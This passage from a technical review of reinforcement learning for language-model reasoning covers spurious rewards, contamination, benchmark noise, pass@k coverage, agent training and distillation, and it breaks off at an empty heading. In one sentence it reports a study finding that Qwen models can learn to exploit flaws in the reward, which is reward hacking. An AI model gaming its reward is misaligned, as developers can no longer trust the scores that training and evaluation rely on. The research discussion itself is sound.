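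The model can't have learned any mathematics from this. Most likely it became more consistent at something it already knew how to do, which was to follow the instruction by working through the problem and putting the answer where the grader checks for it. This 48-point increase, on a model with public training data, means that memorisation isn't needed to explain large gains from meaningless rewards. Memorisation may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500, where there is strong evidence of leakage.

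### Splitting one gain into its parts

Comparing reward schemes roughly divides up the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from correct rewards. Rewarding only the format gave 13.8 points, nearly half the total. Random rewards gave 7.6 points more than that, presumably from habits the model already had and solutions it had memorised. The remaining 7.7 points, about a quarter of the total, required rewards related to whether the answer was right.

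When Shao and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, it gained 27.1 points, 2.0 fewer than when they rewarded correct answers. The most common answer is often right, so this reward does carry information about correctness, but all of that information comes from the model. Better reasoning therefore contributed perhaps 8 points in this case, and only about 2 of those depended on outside information.

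This is an estimate, since the separate effects may not simply add up. A model that learns to finish its answers in the right format may also reason more carefully, and random rewards may improve formatting in a different way. The available evidence also doesn't show how much of the 7.6 points comes from habits and how much from memory. One possible test is to measure the gain separately on problems the model can complete from their opening words and on problems it can't. If memory were the main cause, nearly all of the gain should be on the first group.

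A large part of the gain could also be had without any training. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, two-thirds of the gain from correct rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found, as Liu and colleagues did, that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the official chat template. When Chandak, Goel and Prabhu rechecked published baselines, they listed *Spurious Rewards* first among the papers with discrepancies.

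These proportions do not apply to R1-Zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained intensively in mathematics, so reinforcement learning may have had little left to add, and MATH-500 is an easy test by current standards. DeepSeek's run was far larger and produced a model that wrote much longer solutions. No combination of formatting and prompting in these studies came close to R1-Zero's gain on the AIME, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

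### Noise on a thirty-question test

Many of the smaller claims rest on the AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model solves each question 30% of the time, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 8 points from chance alone. A difference of 10 points between two single runs is then quite likely to be due to chance.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds. Scores on the small tests varied by 5 to 15 points from seed to seed. Changing the sampling temperature could shift the average by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster could shift it by up to 8. Published papers had used between 1 and 64 attempts per question, with different temperatures and length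 limits, so their scores were often not comparable.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" standardised the tests and found that reinforcement learning gave much smaller improvements than the original papers had claimed. For one group of models with 1.5 billion parameters, all the improvements were within the starting model's random variation. However, those models had started from a distilled version of R1, which had already learned to reason at length. Reinforcement learning on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math did better, though the results were often still below those of the instruction-tuned models that Alibaba had made from the same base. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open attempt to reproduce R1-Zero, was an exception and consistently performed competitively.

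Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would cut the standard deviation in the example above from about 8 points to under 3. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and a gain of 62 points is far too large to be noise in any case. Even with many runs, the average can be stable but misleading if a model happens to be good at the 30 questions chosen in a particular year, which is one reason to test it on several years' exams.

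### What survives on newer tests

*Checking the Checkers* notes that the gains from meaningless rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which Qwen2.5 can't have seen in pretraining. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one. This is what one would expect if developers had tuned their methods on the older exam, but it doesn't prove memorisation, because exams differ in difficulty.

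Gains from the larger runs hold up better on new problems. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the trillion-parameter Ring model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, 83.3% on the 2025 exam and 84.2% on the 2026 exam. After the second stage, all three scores were within two points of each other. If the model had relied on remembered questions, its scores should have fallen much further on the newest exam. R1's result on the Chinese olympiad supports the same conclusion. The combined evidence indicates that long reinforcement learning runs on very strong base models produce real improvements on new problems, while many of the gains reported for short runs on Qwen2.5 are partly or wholly artefacts.

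Base models with public training data would be best for settling the question, because anyone can search the data for test problems. Results on the Olmo family mostly concern elicitation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Olmo-3-7B, a well-chosen opening did slightly better on MATH-500 than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the base model could already achieve the whole gain on that test. The random-token experiment on OLMo 2 suggests something similar. However, MATH-500 is too easy to show whether a longer run would have produced further gains, and Olmo-3-7B has about one-hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek's base model.

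### Why base families respond so differently

Some of the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from how researchers compared them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They also trained the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model, which gained only marginally. A model that already answers in the expected format has less to gain from learning to do so. This may help explain why random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in their study but improved Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe with Participation Trophies*.

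Pretraining also gives model families different behaviours, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasoned in code before any reinforcement learning, and it had memorised many of the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the same limit applies to cheating, since a model too weak to find a flaw in the reward can't learn to exploit it. It also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted such cheating even when researchers primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. The stage of pretraining matters as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared two versions of OLMo 2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards, and one changed considerably more.

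The base models also differ in real ability. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above the best of its 16 original attempts, but did not do the same for the Llama model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues think this is because Qwen was already highly accurate on single operations and training taught it to maintain that accuracy over longer calculations. The same recipe can therefore produce a large gain on one base model and almost none on another of the same size, even when the test is clean and the rewards are correct.

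## Whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on problems it has never seen, but it is less clear whether the trained model solves problems that its base model could not have solved with more attempts. Yue and colleagues compared models given many attempts at each problem and concluded that training reduces the number of problems a model can solve, while making it far better at solving the rest. Several later studies report the opposite, mostly using different tasks, longer training or a stricter definition of success.

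### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 base models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response, and drew 1,024 attempts per problem on the two smallest benchmarks and usually 128 on the others.

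On each benchmark, the trained model led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base model caught up and passed it after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Even trained models that led by nearly 30 points on the AIME at k = 1 lost their lead as k increased. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests already had some post-training because reinforcement learning on raw base models was unstable.

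Training made very few new problems solvable, and the models lost more problems than they gained. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which was new.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read all the solutions with correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had sound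 solutions to five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four out of six.

The researchers also tested whether the trained model's solutions were of a kind the base model would write. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a response of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T)·Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 responses to each from both the base model and the trained model, and calculated the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the base model's range, so they looked like typical base-model text. The researchers concluded that training had introduced no new reasoning.

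This evidence is fairly weak because the test covers only two problems and averages perplexity over every token, which can hide a rare but decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea that the base model would produce at that point once in 10,000 attempts. The perplexity of the whole solution would be less than 1% higher than if the model were certain to produce that idea. A solution can therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model even if the model would almost never produce it.

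### Coverage during a training run

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others. They compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. Pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 of 96.2%. Base models therefore do not always score higher at large k. In these runs, coverage hardly changed, and the choice of algorithm made little difference.

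Coverage fell when they trained for longer with GRPO.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the last step, the model solved about 149 more of the 821 test problems on the first attempt than the base model did, but about 43 fewer when both had 256 attempts. Each step used 128 problems, so the model had by then practised each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Its score on those problems had risen much faster than its score on new ones, which suggests that it was partly memorising them. Some of the loss at 256 attempts may therefore come from too much practice on too few problems.

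None of the remedies tested brought the trained model level with the base model. Drawing 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@128 somewhat. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its outputs varied as much as the base model's, also helped slightly. A penalty for drifting from the base model made pass@128 much worse.

Distillation gave a very different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and the resulting model scored well above its base at every k. Without new pretraining, a network of this size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does, but it has difficulty finding the solutions through its own attempts.

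### Counting only sound reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. This makes a high pass@1024 on the exam weak evidence of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. It calls this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", a common name for written reasoning.

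They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had been trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model can't have seen in pretraining. The two models finished close together on MATH-500 and another easy test, and training didn't improve results on Minerva.

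Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 10% of attempts are sound, α is 90% and β is 5%, a sound attempt has an average advantage of about 2.2 and a flawed one about −0.25. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning does. This explains why valid solutions become more common, but not why a model would reach a problem for which it had none.

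The main weakness is that the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, may miss mistakes or favor the longer, more explicit style that training produces. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and agreed with them, but acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write solutions in which the judge finds no error. They also fine-tuned the base model on solutions from different stages of the training run. Fine-tuning on later solutions improved it more, even when the judge had rejected those solutions, so the evidence that the solutions got better does not depend entirely on the judge's verdicts.

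Their coding results avoid the problem, because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained by reinforcement learning from a distilled Qwen model, had higher pass@k than its starting model, with k up to 1,024, on most of the six LiveCodeBench versions tested. Skywork-OR1, from another developer, also kept a lead on the newest version. Its advantage at large k came only from medium and hard problems.

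### Longer training and a harder test

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", trained a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the models had explored much. ProRL reported new patterns of reasoning after training, but also some loss of coverage. The clearest gains were on synthetic reasoning tasks where the starting model was very weak.

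Ordinary mathematics benchmarks are too easy to show whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable, because base models solve nearly all of their problems within 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *MATH-Beyond*, from 53,682 problems in two public training sets. They removed questions that automatic graders often mark wrongly, such as those with several valid answers, and kept only problems that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times. They then took a random sample and kept the problems whose listed answer at least one of two strong closed models could reproduce. Finally, they gave each remaining problem to more than 20 open models, with 1,024 attempts per model.

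The final benchmark has 181 problems that at least one of the models failed on every attempt. All 11 models that the researchers treated as bases failed on 41 of them. The problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10 as judged by GPT-5. The researchers test a trained model on the problems that its starting model failed, and count how many it solves within 1,024 attempts.

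| Trained model | Method | Problems its starting model failed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| ProRL model, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| ProRL model, version 2 | Reinforcement learning, longer | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
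| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Prolonged training therefore added little on these problems, as the second version of the ProRL model solved only two more than the first. Skywork-OR1 did better, perhaps because its developers trained it at a higher temperature and took steps to keep its outputs varied. It also started from a larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. The researchers point out that the distilled models had a different training setup too, but those models solved enough additional problems to show that many of them are within the capacity of small networks.

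Some of the newly solved problems may have been solved by luck. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving it at least once in another 1,024 without training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend measuring the starting model again before training, but they count every problem the trained model solves as an expansion. A second run of the starting model would show how many of the six to 11 problems solved by the smaller models needed training.

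### What the base model must already contain

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own models for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, so they knew exactly which problems each model had been trained on. The models had 100 million parameters, and their pretraining data was 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as questions about the numbers of animals in different zoos. Each problem required two to ten arithmetic operations. Because a program had generated the problems, it could check every step of a solution, and a solution counted only if all its steps were correct.

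The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the models could already solve nearly all of them with enough attempts. On longer problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations was less useful, because the base model almost never solved them and had few successes to learn from.

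A second experiment varied the base model's exposure to a second setting, such as schools instead of zoos. The models trained on problems of every length in the first setting, but only on two-operation problems in the second. When problems from the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to that setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

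Zhang and colleagues think this explains the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning adds capability. Researchers who test familiar mathematics and coding find no new solvable problems, while those who test unfamiliar tasks just beyond what the model can already do find many. The explanation fits most of the evidence, but the 1% threshold should not be taken literally. In this experiment, 1% is roughly 100 million tokens, while 1% of a modern pretraining set would be hundreds of billions. Nobody yet knows whether a large model needs a certain share of the data, a certain number of examples, or neither.

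They also found that some further next-token training before reinforcement learning worked better than spending all the compute on reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, the combination did 10.8% better, a gain attributable to continued pretraining.

### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models to combine functions they already knew. According to Zhang and colleagues, after reinforcement learning the models could solve combinations that they had not practised and that the base model could not solve. This is a practical example of the composition argument that reliable steps make longer solutions possible.

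Others have found the same effect on different tasks. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training helped with larger sets of numbers and with tree shapes the model had not practised, although some lopsided shapes remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average scores, not coverage, so they show that the models got better at combining skills but not necessarily that new problems became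 solvable.

Models that know the separate skills a problem requires may still not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples and then practised chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning. This training extended the skill to longer chains if the examples had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if they had included only separate problems, even though the models knew every step. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that models became good at two mathematical skills separately but usually failed problems that needed both. On problems that required an entirely new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

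In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment, practice on single operations was enough, probably because the test problems listed the operations in order. A model that must work out how to combine two skills faces a harder task, and may need to see some examples of this first. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks for this reason, and reports that doing so also improves the separate skills.

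### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching or running code, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Some tasks can't be done in a single step, no matter how many times the agent tries. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first learn who the director is. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T steps.

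One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained by GRPO on 200 questions that required searching, and a second learned by imitating expert solutions to the same questions. Each version was then tested on 100 problems of each kind, with 64 attempts per problem and up to five searches per attempt.

| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
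| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning's lead grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of capability, but too few problems changed to establish that. Reinforcement learning made five problems newly solvable and lost one. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which neither version was trained on, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. Nine dependent-search problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about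 2% of the time.

A later study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding on a wider range of tasks. It tested agents on programming, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. But with a tight limit on steps, their advantage shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better.

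To find out why, the researchers put Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained version chose better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained version completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for Qwen3-4B. Most of the gain therefore came from recovering after errors, which takes extra steps.

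Zhu and colleagues also show how a trained agent can go beyond its starting model without taking any single action that looks new. On a set of command-line tasks, the starting model gave the trained agent's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own actions. Over a complete successful run, the small differences compounded, so the starting model would almost never produce the whole sequence. Judging a run by its individual actions therefore has the same weakness as the perplexity test, since each part of a solution can look familiar even if the whole is very rare.

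### How far the findings conflict

Yue and colleagues agree with Wen and colleagues about ordinary pass@k on mathematics, but the two groups disagree about how many of the base model's correct answers come from sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found sound ones, but for only a handful of AIME problems and with a 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions from a larger model, but relied on an imperfect judge. It is quite possible that base models can solve most of these problems by reasoning, and that their lead at 1,024 attempts still comes from guesses. Human checks of the solutions that the judge rejected would do much to settle the disagreement.

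The coding results conflict more directly. Both teams used LiveCodeBench, where guessing is not a serious problem, and both included models that had started from distilled versions of Qwen. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones, while Wen and colleagues found lasting gains from AceReason and Skywork-OR1. Task familiarity can't explain the difference, because both teams tested the same kind of task. The most likely explanation is the training recipe, including the choice of problems and how well training kept the model's outputs varied. Loss of coverage would then be a common but avoidable result of reinforcement learning.

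What the model practises matters more than training length alone. Yue and colleagues' longer run, in which the model practised repeatedly on 2,000 problems, reduced coverage. ProRL's longer run on varied tasks improved the model where it had been weak, but the model solved only a few new problems on MATH-Beyond. These findings are compatible because they come from different tasks. They suggest that more steps help only while the training set still contains problems that the model solves some of the time.

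Many of the favourable results also come from models that had already had considerable post-training. AceReason, Skywork-OR1 and the ProRL model started from distilled models, and the agents in both studies started from models that could already follow instructions. These results show that reinforcement learning can add to earlier post-training, which is what matters to a developer working on a fixed base, but not that reinforcement learning alone would have achieved as much from the raw base model.

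### What a gain in reliability is worth

Even if coverage never grew, the gain in reliability would often be worth more than the problems lost. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the base model solved 43 more problems than the trained model when given 256 attempts at each and a way to recognise the correct answer, while the trained model solved 149 more on the first attempt. Even with a good checker, reliability saves compute. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, while one that solves it 80% of the time needs 1.25, so each success takes one-fortieth of the compute if the attempts are equally long.

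Without a checker, a user can take the most common of several answers, but this works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one. Raising the correct answer's frequency from 20% to 60% guarantees this, given enough attempts, although both models have the same coverage. For actions that can't be undone, such as making a payment or deleting a database, only the first attempt counts. Zhu and colleagues' results are a concern for such actions because an agent may complete more tasks overall while making slightly worse individual decisions.

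Making a model more reliable can also help it solve a wider range of problems later, because harder problems come within reach of training. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within many, and choosing again as it improves. Training can undermine this process if it eliminates rare solutions. If the success rate on a problem falls from 2% to zero, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts falls from 28% to zero, and the model can no longer learn from that problem directly. A developer who plans several rounds of training therefore has a practical reason to protect pass@k, even if customers only see the first answer.

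## Distillation from stronger models and small reasoning datasets

Reinforcement learning helps little on problems the model almost never solves. Distillation avoids this limit because a stronger teacher model supplies solutions the student would not have found. On small open models, distillation has usually added more than reinforcement learning, often with much less computing power. But someone has to build the teacher first, so it is less clear how much distillation could improve open models if no one were building stronger models.

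### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest procedure is supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that it writes before an answer. A developer collects problems, has the teacher attempt each one several times, and usually discards the attempts with wrong answers. Training then makes every token of the remaining solutions more likely, by minimising

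−Σ log P_student(token t | problem and earlier tokens)

The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even with a closed model that outsiders can reach only by sending it requests.

A second procedure makes the student match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher would continue a solution with "so" 60% of the time, "but" 30% and "wait" 10%. A written solution contains only one of these words, whereas the probabilities show the student all three options and how good each one is. At each position, training minimises

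−Σ P_teacher(v)·log P_student(v)

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. The two models normally need the same vocabulary, and the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed developers rarely provide in full.

In both procedures the student practises on text that, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) points out, it would rarely produce on its own. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that its training never covered. On-policy distillation has the student write the attempt and the teacher grade it, token by token. In the form that *Hesitation-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets out for ordinary language models, each token gets the advantage

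A = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher 40%, the advantage is 1.4 and training makes it more likely. The update then works as in reinforcement learning, except that every token has its own advantage. This method doesn't need an answer key, but the advantage measures only how closely the student's choices agree with the teacher's, not whether they are right.

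According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of the Chinese model families Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation. Alibaba compared it with reinforcement learning in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions. That model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

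The method doesn't always work well. Each update changes the student, and therefore the attempts it learns from next. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Some students barely change, even where their predictions differ greatly from the teacher's. Others degenerate, because matching the teacher on individual tokens can also make failed solutions more likely, and the teacher's grades become unreliable on the poor attempts that follow. By contrast, *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* found that the teacher's grades were most useful on failing attempts and noisy on those already going well. The two findings are probably compatible, since a teacher may grade ordinary mistakes well but give no useful signal on incoherent text.

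In a variant that needs less compute, the student writes all its attempts before training, and the teacher grades that fixed set. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that this is often better than collecting new attempts throughout training, and suggests choosing between the two methods based on how much the student and teacher overlap at the start.

Distillation adds little capability when the teacher is barely better than the student. *Miles v0.1* describes a run in which the teacher was a copy of the student trained with five steps of reinforcement learning. Distillation shortened the student's responses by more than half but did not reliably change its accuracy.

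### The same base with and without a teacher

*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. In one run, DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for over 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step. In the other, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.

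| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model's lead on the AIME was nearly as large when each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 64 samples, so distillation had improved more than its consistency. DAPO, a better reinforcement learning algorithm, did not close the gap either, reaching about 50% on the AIME from the same base model.

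Distillation was probably much cheaper as well. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's distilled models trained on them two or three times. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training this model would take between 1,200 and 1,700 GPU-hours on DeepSeek's hardware. That comes to a few thousand dollars at the company's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The other run had to generate more than five million attempts and train on them.

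DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning experiments below this size, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to bring Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for that model's conventional assistant version. Distillation brought the slightly newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 55.5%, and even a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.9%.

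| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
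| R1, the finished teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Llama and Qwen respond very differently to reinforcement learning, but small models from the two families performed similarly after training on 800,000 examples from the same teacher, even though only the Qwen model had been specialised for mathematics. Llama was slightly ahead at programming. Training on enough worked solutions seems to make up for much of what a base model's pretraining left out.

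Even after distillation, the smallest student is weaker than GPT-4o on some benchmarks. It is far better at competition mathematics and has a higher rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site (954 against 759). But it solves only about half as many LiveCodeBench problems and does much worse on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

### Recipes with a thousand examples

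Other groups soon reported large gains from far fewer examples. A Berkeley lab released Sky-T1 in January 2025, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) followed within weeks. All three started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the assistant Alibaba had made from its 32-billion-parameter base model.

| Recipe | Examples | Source of the reasoning | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
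|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview, an open Alibaba model | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed Google model | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | R1 and other reasoning models | 16.5% | 57.1% |

The starting scores differ by ten points, or three questions, even though they are for the same model on the same exam, so a difference of that size between the finished models would mean little. Part of the s1 result also comes from software that adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop early. Without that software, s1 scored 50.0%.

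Training Sky-T1 took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100s and cost about $450. Training s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at DeepSeek's assumed rate. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on all 59,000 examples from which they had picked their thousand. This took 394 GPU-hours and raised the score without the added "Wait" from 50.0% to 53.3%, or one more question answered correctly.

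So few examples can't contain much mathematics. Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that the examples show it how to use what it knows. As evidence, they trained an older Alibaba model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples, and it scored only about 10% on the AIME. Model size also seems to matter. The Berkeley team tried its recipe on Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and found modest gains and repetitive outputs. One 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench.

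More data does help weaker students. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples with solutions by QwQ-32B. The resulting model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. They found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Small sets of examples, then, mostly elicit skills that a strong base model already has, while a student that lacks those skills needs hundreds of thousands of solutions.

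### Costs that the recipes leave out

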